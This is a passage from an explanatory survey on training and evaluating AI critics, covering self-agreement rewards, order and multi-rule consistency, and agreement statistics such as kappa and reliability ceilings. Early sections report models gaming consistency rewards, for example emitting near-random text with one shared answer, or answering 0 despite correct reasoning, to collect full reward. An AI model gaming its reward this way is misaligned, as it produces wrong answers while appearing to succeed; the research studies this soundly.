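Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the same kind of training for longer and on larger datasets. At first Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as fast as it did with gold labels. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with gold labels kept producing gradual gains. As accuracy fell, the self-agreement reward suddenly rose, and the model began writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The model also collapsed when trained on an easier dataset for more than two passes.

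*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose reward depended only on whether its final answers matched each other. After 846 training steps on science problems, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its sampled answers agreed, so it earned the full reward both times, even though its own reasoning had reached the correct answer.

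*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) formalizes the argument for a single question, showing that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. A model can settle on an answer to each question in this way without giving the same answer to all of them. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems alone, the model settled on one answer per problem for nearly all of them, and accuracy stayed high. They suspect that the votes on such a small set soon become unanimous, leaving nothing more to learn. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the votes are split, and giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes the easiest way to make the votes agree.

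Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which they could find using gold labels for a held-out 1% of the DAPO problems. They also trained on only the easiest third of the problems, judged by either the model's success rate or the size of its majorities, and this prevented collapse through three passes over the data. Finally, they took the majority labels from a frozen copy of the starting model, which kept training stable and reached similar accuracy. Giving the same answer to every question no longer earns much reward with frozen labels, because the stored labels differ from question to question. However, any wrong labels stay wrong throughout training.

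Later remedies have the same limitation unless they bring in outside information. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewards agreement between a model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. The accuracy of the model's votes held steady in runs where it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. But a model that gave the same answer to every question would still agree across both wordings, so this method seems to make collapse harder to reach without removing the reward for it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the votes with external tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. Such tools can check arithmetic, but they can't determine which of two poems is better.

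In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the errors in majority labels into two parts. One comes from sampling too few answers, and the other from the answer the model gives most often being wrong. In the ten-item example, a vote of five calls gives the wrong label 16% of the time on an easier item and 68% of the time on a harder one. With more calls, the error rate falls towards zero on the easier item but rises towards 100% on the harder one. Their method makes smaller updates where the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. The method addresses only the sampling error, and they point out that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

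### Paying only for two correct verdicts

A gold label is one such form of supervision. Whitehouse and colleagues reward their critic only when it matches the label in both orders. The table compares the average reward for four kinds of behavior under this rule and two simpler ones.

| Behavior | Reward for each correct verdict | Reward for choosing the same response twice | Reward for two correct verdicts |
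|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong in both orders | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first response | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the critic is right with probability *a* in one order and *b* in the other, and the calls are independent, the expected reward for two correct verdicts is *a* × *b*, so raising either probability never lowers it. At *a* = *b* = 0.4, a self-agreement reward would push both towards 0, while this reward pushes both towards 1. The critic therefore has no incentive to be consistently wrong, at least by the standard of the gold label. But a critic that strongly favours the first response has *a* near 1 and *b* near 0, so almost every attempt gets no reward, and GRPO has little to reinforce until the critic occasionally gets the harder order right.

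Whitehouse and colleagues derived the gold labels from how they built the 22,000 training pairs. For 17,000 everyday requests, they made the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer.

They then trained several 8-billion-parameter critics from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs drawn from benchmarks with checkable answers. They also tested EvalPlanner, a critic of the same size trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization. The figures below are percentages of pairs.

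| Critic | Correct, first order | Correct, second order | Correct in both | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained as a critic | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| EvalPlanner | 53.0 | 52.4 | 37.3 | 25.7 |
| RL, each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| RL, each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| RL, reward for two correct verdicts | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

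Including both orders in the training data hardly changed the flip rate. Changing the reward cut it from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, but the critic was no more accurate on a single call. Of the 8.1 percentage points of flips that disappeared, 4.8 became correct in both orders, and most of the other 3.3 presumably became wrong in both. About 59% of the lost flips therefore became correct, which is close to the critic's accuracy on a single call. The reward made the critic more consistent but apparently did not improve its ability to pick the right answer.

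Comparing critics by flip rate can favor the less accurate one. EvalPlanner flipped on 25.7% of pairs, fewer than any of the pairwise critics trained with RL, but it was barely better than chance on a single call. The critic trained on both orders flipped on 36.8%, yet it was correct in both orders more often than EvalPlanner. On JudgeBench, a smaller set of 350 harder pairs, EvalPlanner flipped more often than that critic (30.5% against 27.7%) and was correct in both orders less often (30.3% against 42.0%).

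The reward for two correct verdicts had a smaller effect on JudgeBench. Flips fell from 27.7% to 26.0%, and pairs correct in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, or by about 12 pairs. The scores Whitehouse and colleagues report for their main 8-billion-parameter critic match those of the version trained on both orders without this reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise critic, which scored each response by itself from 0 to 10, so the order of the responses could not affect its ratings. It earned a reward when the better response in a training pair got the higher score. On PPE Correctness, it ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on only 9.4%. They conclude that it outperforms the pairwise critics on the stricter measure, which counts a pair as correct only if the critic is right in both orders.

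This comparison favours the pointwise critic, because a pairwise critic must be right twice to get credit for a pair. If coin flips settled its ties, the pointwise critic would be right on 58.5% of pairs, almost exactly the single-call accuracy of the pairwise critics. The 70-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern, with 71.9% for the pointwise critic after coin flips and 72.9% and 72.3% for the pairwise critic in the two orders. On these pairs, then, pointwise scoring improved stability but not accuracy. It is still useful, because a tie shows that the critic can't separate two responses, while a single pairwise verdict doesn't show whether it would flip if the responses were swapped.

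### Making 57 rules agree

Consistency can also mean that a critic's overall verdict follows from its verdicts on individual rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, published in November 2026, tests this with 57 short rules based on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In one example, a chatbot tells a tired parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests a dose. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

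A violation of any rule counts as a violation of the whole set. Verdicts are coded as 1 for "yes, violated", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no", so the verdict on the whole set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. All six models tested often broke this condition, almost always by giving the whole set a lower verdict. Their verdicts were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Instructing the models to go through every rule before deciding made three of them more consistent and two less consistent.

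The researchers then used GRPO to train one model, Gemma 4 31B, to make its verdict on the whole set of rules agree with a frozen copy's verdicts on single rules. The copy judged each rule twice, and the critic's reward was the estimated probability that the highest of the copy's verdicts matched the critic's verdict. For example, suppose the copy says "yes" once and "no" once on each of two rules, and "no" both times on the other 55. The estimated chance that at least one rule gets a "yes" is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the critic gets a reward of 0.75 for answering "yes" on the whole set and 0.25 for answering "no". Small additional rewards covered the format, including whether the overall verdict matched the rule-by-rule list in the same response.

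The critic might also have become consistent by changing its judgments of individual rules. To discourage this, the researchers changed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is averaged over the trained model's responses. They used a forward KL penalty, which is averaged over the reference model's responses and so penalizes the critic for making those responses unlikely.

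On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the critic's verdicts on the full set of rules but only 3.7% of its judgments on individual rules, so it mostly changed the verdicts it was meant to change. The critic's reasoning about the full set also grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

These results don't show that the new verdicts are better. The researchers had no gold labels, and they say it would be "equally valid" to train in the opposite direction, so that judgments of single rules match the verdict on the full set. That could reduce inconsistency just as much, but the critic would judge that the melatonin answer complies with the advice rule instead of judging that it violates the set. Legal interpretation offers some support for either choice, since courts often read one provision in light of the others. A reader who knows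 that the set includes both "be thorough but efficient" and "be concise and conversational" may reasonably apply each less strictly.

The frozen target may also contain many false alarms. If the copy wrongly reported a violation of each of the 57 rules 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, a response that broke no rules would still get at least one "yes" 68% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The critic would learn to repeat these false alarms. Some of what the researchers call leniency could therefore be the critic correctly ignoring weak complaints, and false alarms could also explain some of the growth in inconsistency as rules are added.

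The researchers argue that whoever writes the rules should make the choice explicit. They also used a program to rewrite the rules without changing the critic, and the two best rewrites added an explicit order of priority. These made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

### Training for consistency or calculating it

*FairJudge* and *TrustJudge* both address a contradiction in which a critic scores one response higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. *FairJudge* trains the critic in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on judgments with explicit rubrics, direct preference optimization to reduce the influence of length, order and format, and GRPO with what it calls a consistency reward.

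The stability reward largely rewards agreement with reference scores. A pairwise verdict earns 2 if it matches the order of the two reference scores and 0 otherwise, while a pointwise score earns 2 minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0. If the reference scores are 8 for response A and 6 for response B, a critic that prefers A in the direct comparison but scores A at 6 and B at 7 contradicts itself. It earns 2 for the comparison, 0 for A's score and 1 for B's. The reward doesn't compare the critic's verdicts with each other, so the critic loses reward only because its scores are far from the references. A critic becomes consistent under this reward by matching the references in both formats, so it gains nothing from being consistently wrong unless the references are wrong too.

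The 8-billion-parameter *FairJudge* critic gave matching pointwise and pairwise judgments 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model. On a separate test, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the GRPO stage, agreement was 74.5%, so that stage accounts for about a third of the gain. The consistency figures cover only the base model and the finished critic, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the consistency reward. The consistency test came from the same data pipeline as the training examples, and results on other data could be weaker.

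*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves the critic as it is and changes how a program reads its output. Normally the program takes only the score the critic prints. Suppose a critic gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. If it prints its most likely score, both responses get a 4. TrustJudge instead takes the average weighted by probability, which is 4.4 for the first and 3.6 for the second. It also has the critic score responses out of 100 and converts those scores to the original scale.

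For pairwise verdicts, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities from both presentation orders. If the critic favours A by 0.7 to 0.2 in one order and B by 0.5 to 0.4 in the other, the totals are 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so A wins. The usual method would record a tie because the two verdicts contradict each other.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the critic, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and the share of five-response sets containing a contradictory ranking fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Exact matches with the human-checked verdicts rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6%. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, they rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Most of the contradictory rankings involved ties, as when a critic rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. A tie also counts as an error whenever the reference verdict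 names a winner, so breaking it can only raise agreement on those pairs.

The percentages for the two methods come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. TrustJudge needs no labels or training, and it can recover preferences that a printed score doesn't show. But if the critic reliably favours longer responses, TrustJudge's averages will have the same bias. *FairJudge* can correct a bias like that, provided its reference labels don't share it.

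TrustJudge also depends on the critic's probabilities reflecting how unsure it is. If training has pushed those probabilities to 0 and 1, averaging has no effect. Critics that reason before they answer may pose a similar problem, because their reasoning has often settled the score before they print it. In the one reasoning model that Wang, Song and colleagues tested, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, scores and comparisons conflicted on 58.8% of pairs. TrustJudge reduced this to 49.3%, still well above the 29.7% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B without TrustJudge.

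## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they miss?

The simplest agreement statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It depends heavily on how common each label is. If the gold label is "pass" for 95 of 100 answers, a critic that passes every answer without reading it still reaches 95% agreement.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by chance:

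κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, which is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same share of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The table shows two sets of 100 answers, each rated by a critic and a human.

| | First set | Second set |
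|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 90 |
| Both fail | 45 | 0 |
| Only the critic passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the human passes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the first set, each rater passes half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. In the second set, each rater passes 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

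This prevalence effect is common in research on language models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of 0 because one gave the same answer every time. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

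Kappa is rightly low in the second set. The critic and the human each failed five answers but never the same one, so there is no evidence that the critic can recognize a bad answer. This result is based on few failures, though, and if both had failed just one of the 90 answers they both passed, kappa would have been 0.11. A test with more answers that deserve to fail would be more informative.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately skewed test sets and instead reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus 1. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks when one label dominates. For the second set, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. A critic that passed every answer in that set would score higher on both, at 0.90 and 0.95, but its kappa would be 0.

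Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 critics. They report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably reflects how the critics handled ties, because the percentage excluded pairs that humans called ties but kappa apparently did not. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only about 10 points.

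A developer might consider using kappa as a training reward, since a critic couldn't get a high kappa by passing everything. But kappa is defined only for a batch of verdicts, and giving each verdict its batch's kappa would reward the bad verdicts along with the good. Small batches may also contain no answers that deserve to fail. If 5% of answers deserve to fail, this happens in 36% of batches of 20. In those batches, kappa is 0 whether the critic wrongly fails one answer or 19, and it is undefined if the critic correctly passes them all.

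The numerator of kappa, p_o − p_e, can be written as an average reward per verdict. When 95% of gold labels are passes, a "pass" verdict earns 0.05 if the gold label is "pass" and loses 0.95 if it is "fail", while a "fail" verdict earns 0 (leaving out a constant factor of 2). A critic that passes everything averages 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, because wrongly passing a failing answer lowers the reward 19 times as much as wrongly failing a passing one.

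Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel this weighting. For example, on a failing answer, rewards of −0.95 and 0 produce the same advantages as ordinary rewards of 0 and 1. The weighting has an effect only if the developer leaves out that division, as the Evon developers did. Training on a balanced mix of passing and failing answers is simpler.

### Distance and order

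Ordinary kappa treats a score of 7 instead of 8 as just as bad as a 1 instead of 8. Several other statistics take account of the size or the order of the scores:

- Quadratically weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. It compares the total penalty with the penalty from pairing the two raters' scores at random.
- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it works for labels as well as scores.
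- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Its "absolute agreement" version counts a constant gap between raters as error, but its "consistency" version ignores it.
- Rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, compares only the order of the items. Pearson's correlation also uses the distances between scores, but ignores differences in the raters' averages and spreads.

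Suppose five essays have gold scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a critic scores every essay two points low, at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's and rank correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, using squared distances | 0.40 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Ordinary kappa | −0.14 |

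The critic scores each essay 2 points too low, so the average squared difference used in weighted kappa is 2² = 4. Pairing the scores at random would give an average of 8, so kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The critic would rank the essays perfectly, but at a pass mark of 6 it would fail two of the three that deserve to pass.

Reporting several statistics helps only if they miss different problems. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports Kendall's rank correlation, the consistency ICC and mean squared error for critics that rate text. Only the squared error would reveal the two-point shift, but it doesn't separate severity from disagreement about particular essays.

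### The reliability ceiling

Noise in human ratings limits correlations just as noise in a critic's ratings does, so even a perfect critic wouldn't correlate perfectly with them. Suppose a panel's mean rating is M = T + E, where T is the quality the raters are trying to report and E is the noise left after averaging. The reliability of the mean, R, is the share of its variance that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(M). If a critic reports T exactly and E is unrelated to T, the correlation between the critic's ratings and the panel's mean is

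Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(M)) = √R

*SCRIBE* (2026) calls this limit the noise ceiling, and it follows from a result Charles Spearman published in 1904. Larger panels raise the ceiling. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the mean of n people's ratings has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The worked example uses data from Uehara (2026), *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*. About 80 trained raters scored the fluency of people speaking English as a second language, and the reliability of a single rater was 0.371. The table shows what the formulas give for three panel sizes.

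| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their mean | Highest correlation for a perfect critic | Expected correlation for one more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The last two columns differ because a perfect critic adds no noise, while another human does. A critic that correlates at 0.45 with one person's ratings is therefore above the human–human level of 0.37 but well below the 0.61 a perfect critic would reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives similar ceilings for quadratically weighted kappa, one for a perfect essay scorer and a lower one for a scorer with errors as large as a human rater's. Uto also shows that human–human agreement, which researchers often treat as the ceiling, can be lower than the true ceiling.

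A critic may pass the human–human level only because it is less noisy than one person, which is also true of the average of several people. Passing that level therefore doesn't show that the critic is better than humans. The formula also counts any bias the raters share as part of T, so a critic that matches T perfectly has the same bias. A critic that saw the panel's ratings in training can exceed the ceiling by reproducing the noise in those ratings.

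A crude proxy can also exceed human raters' level of agreement. Uehara built a fluency score from four measures of pauses and speaking rate, plus a speech recognizer's confidence score. It correlated at 0.76 with the average rating from 80 raters, above Uehara's human benchmarks of 0.62 for a single trained rater and 0.73 for the median rater. Adding a language model's fluency rating raised the correlation to 0.82. But the formula ignores what the speaker means, and a learner could raise the score by reciting memorized sentences without pausing.

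### Testing critics against human panels

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tests critics in two steps. Fifty-four critics and three human experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and gave no, partial or full credit. To pass the first step, a critic needed scores that correlated with the experts' average at 0.80 or more, and 36 did. A consistently harsh critic can still pass this step, so the second step uses kappa. It takes the critic's average kappa with the experts, subtracts the average kappa between experts, and divides by the standard deviation of the experts' three pairwise kappas. The paper labels a critic "human-like" if this z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1.

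Twenty-three critics were human-like and four were super-consistent. The four had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, while the average between experts was 0.801. These gaps are tiny, and the label depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers. The baseline also shifts with the critic under test, so GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806 while Bagel 34B counted as super-consistent with 0.804. If the cutoff were 1.5 instead of 1, no critic would be super-consistent.

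Even if a critic really agreed with experts more often than they agree with each other, the result would be hard to interpret. A critic that always gave the experts' majority score would produce this result. It might be filtering out careless mistakes, or it might be missing subtleties that only one expert noticed. Han and colleagues say that they can't distinguish these possibilities with their benchmark. Each critic's score was also the average of two calls, which reduces its noise, while each expert scored an answer once.

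Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a critic could replace one member of a panel. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one person and treat the others as the reference.
2. On each item, check whether the critic or the person left out is closer to the reference. A tie counts for both.
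3. Calculate the share of items on which each is at least as close as the other. The critic beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of a critic.
4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The critic passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose an expert is closer to the reference on 20% of items, the critic is closer on 12%, and they tie on the rest. Ties count for both, so the expert's share is 0.88 and the critic's is 0.80. With enough items, the test counts the critic as beating the expert, because 0.80 is higher than 0.88 − 0.2. A critic that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute at its price, but it may still be worse than the person it replaces.

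Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval (a set of rated summaries), while most passed on restaurant reviews. With four examples, two models passed on SummEval. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible critic under this test gives the panel's majority vote, or its mean when the ratings are scores. The test therefore treats any mistake the panel shares as the right answer.

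The original test requires each person to rate many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by drawing three human ratings for each item, replacing one with the critic's, and recalculating Krippendorff's alpha. The critic passes if it is clear that the panel's disagreement, 1 − alpha, rises by less than 10%. If alpha is 0.60 for the humans, it must stay above 0.56 with the critic. Critics passed in 71 of 201 combinations of critic and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. In 49 of the 71, agreement was higher with the critic on the panel than with three humans.

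One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has independent gold labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, as they were on 94% of these images. In simulations, a critic that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for panels with an alpha of at least 0.2.

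A critic that passes a replacement test can still be less useful than another person. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on ratings of written explanations. Swapping in a larger model usually kept alpha the same or raised it. But when they used two of five people's ratings to estimate the majority vote of all five, adding a model gave a correlation of 0.83 with that vote, while adding a third person gave 0.89. The result of any such test also depends on who is on the panel. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one critic's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' scores, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of crowdworkers who rated the same summaries.

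### Patterns that agreement cannot certify

Researchers often use a critic's labels to measure a trend or a difference between groups. High agreement on individual labels doesn't guarantee that the result is right. Suppose the first set of 100 answers, where kappa was 0.8, has 50 long answers and 50 short ones, and the human passes 25 of each. If the critic's five wrong passes are all on long answers and its five wrong fails are all on short ones, it passes 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones, a 20-point difference where the human finds none. If the wrong passes were all on short answers and the wrong fails all on long ones, short answers would have the 20-point advantage. Kappa is 0.8 in both cases, because it depends only on how many errors of each kind there are.

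Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a general version of this in a study of whether toxicity rises with reply depth in 1.25 million news comments. For a fixed number of errors of each kind, the measured rise is steepest when the wrong "toxic" labels fall on the deepest comments and the wrong "not toxic" labels on the shallowest. The reverse arrangement gives the steepest fall, and almost every value in between is also possible. In their data, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the human raters do could produce a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 percentage points per level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12.

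Real models make errors that follow such patterns. Toxicity fell by 0.12 points per level of reply depth according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 according to Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those that contained four or more such words. Deeper replies address another commenter more often, so Haiku wrongly flagged more of them. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two-thirds of Haiku's error in the trend disappeared. The standard correction for a labeler's overall error rates increased the error, moving the trend from 0.93 to 2.02, because it assumes that errors are equally common at every depth.

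The proof describes the worst case, but agreement is still informative in practice. On six of the seven sets of conversations that Yue and Vance studied, models with a higher kappa tended to distort the depth trend less. No model with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a pattern. The models they tested on the news comments had kappas of only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater, so a comparison with humans would have raised doubts about all of them. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing among them. When seven models each flagged as many comments as the human raters, the two with the highest kappas, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku, distorted the trend most.

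Checking agreement separately at each depth would have exposed the problem, as would checking long and short answers separately in the smaller example. Yue and Vance go further and use human labels to estimate the trend itself. They choose the comments that affect the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise measured with Haiku.

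## What does a critic learn when it is rewarded for matching human labels?

A critic rewarded for matching human labels learns to predict how people will label an answer. When people disagree, the form of the reward determines which summary of their labels the critic reports.

Suppose seven people score the same answer from 1 to 5, and their scores are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5. In training, the gold label is one of these scores, drawn at random, and the critic must give a single score. The table shows how each possible score would do on average.

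| Critic's score | Chance of an exact match | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 2.00 | 7.14 |
| 2 | 0% | 1.86 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.71 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.57 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 29% | 2.00 | 7.14 |

The seven people scored the answer 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5. If only exact matches earn a reward, the critic does best by reporting 1, the most common score, although four of the seven people gave a 4 or 5. If it loses reward in proportion to its absolute error, it does best with 4, the median. Raising the reported score slightly moves it closer to each higher score and away from each lower one by the same amount, so raising it helps until at least half the scores are at or below it. With squared error, the best report is 3, the mean, even though nobody gave that score, because the distances to the scores below it and above it both total 6 points.

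A pairwise verdict is scored by exact match, with only two options. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, the critic gets the most reward by always choosing A, just as it would if they all preferred A. Choosing A only 60% of the time would match just 52% of the labels (0.6² + 0.4²). After training, the critic's repeated votes therefore no longer reflect the annotators' disagreement either.

To report the whole spread, the critic has to state a probability for each score and earn its reward under a proper scoring rule, a rule under which honest probabilities earn the most on average. The Brier rule is one example. If the critic gives score k the probability p_k, and the gold label turns out to be y, its reward is 2p_y − Σp_k². Writing q_k for the share of people who would give score k, the average reward is

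Σq_k² − Σ(p_k − q_k)²

The critic's probabilities affect only the last sum, which is zero when they equal the real shares. In the example, assigning a probability of 3/7 to a score of 1 and 2/7 each to 4 and 5 gives an average reward of 0.35, while assigning all the probability to 1 gives −0.14.

Ordinary supervised training already uses a proper scoring rule, because it maximizes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. A model trained this way to print a score with no reasoning should ideally end up with a 43% probability on 1, whereas RL with an exact-match reward pushes that probability towards 100%. Both models would print 1 as their top choice, but only the supervised model's probabilities would still reflect the people who disagreed. If the dataset's publishers have already reduced the seven scores to an average or a majority vote, the critic learns that summary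 instead.

### Kappa as a reward

Researchers who build automatic essay scorers were using RL to raise agreement with people years before reasoning critics existed. They usually report quadratically weighted kappa, so they tried using it as the reward. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, blame its cumbersome usual definition for how little people understood about its relation to squared error and correlation. If x is the scorer's rating and y the human one, some algebra gives a simpler form:

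κ = 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Maximizing kappa is different from minimizing squared error, because kappa is higher when the scorer's ratings are as spread out as the human ones. Suppose a scorer predicts the average score people would give each answer, and its predictions correlate at 0.5 with the actual labels. Its predictions then have half the standard deviation of the labels, and kappa is 0.40. If the scorer doubles every prediction's distance from the overall average, kappa rises to 0.50, but the mean squared error grows by a third. With an overall average of 2.5, the answer in the seven-person example would get 3.5 instead of 3. The score that maximizes kappa for an answer therefore depends on the scores of the other answers as well as on what people think of that answer.

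Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Incorporating Rating Schema via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks on human-scored school essays on eight topics. Kappa measures agreement with the human scores across a batch of essays, so their program put each essay in a pack of 64 with randomly chosen others and calculated the pack's kappa. It repeated this for seven packs and used the average kappa as the essay's reward. Kappa on held-out essays rose from 0.687 to 0.698 with one type of network and from 0.712 to 0.724 with another, and it improved on all eight topics.

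However, the first type of network reached 0.699 without any RL when Wang and colleagues trained it to minimize squared error. They had switched to a classifier that treats each score as a separate category because RL needs a probability for every possible score, but the classifier did badly on wide scales. For this type of network, RL only made up for the loss from the switch. On essays scored from 0 to 60, the RL-trained classifier was still well behind the squared-error version, at 0.545 against 0.604.

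In *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2024) avoided the classifier by having a language model write its scores as text, one for each trait, such as content or organization. They combined three rewards: kappa across a batch of four essays, kappa across the traits of a single essay, and a penalty based on squared error. Average kappa rose from 0.695 to 0.699 for a smaller model and from 0.702 to 0.705 for a larger one. The smaller model's kappa fell to 0.691 with the kappa rewards alone and was 0.696 with the error penalty alone. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that even a developer who cares only about kappa may do better with a reward that reflects how far off each score was.

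### Three reasoning critics

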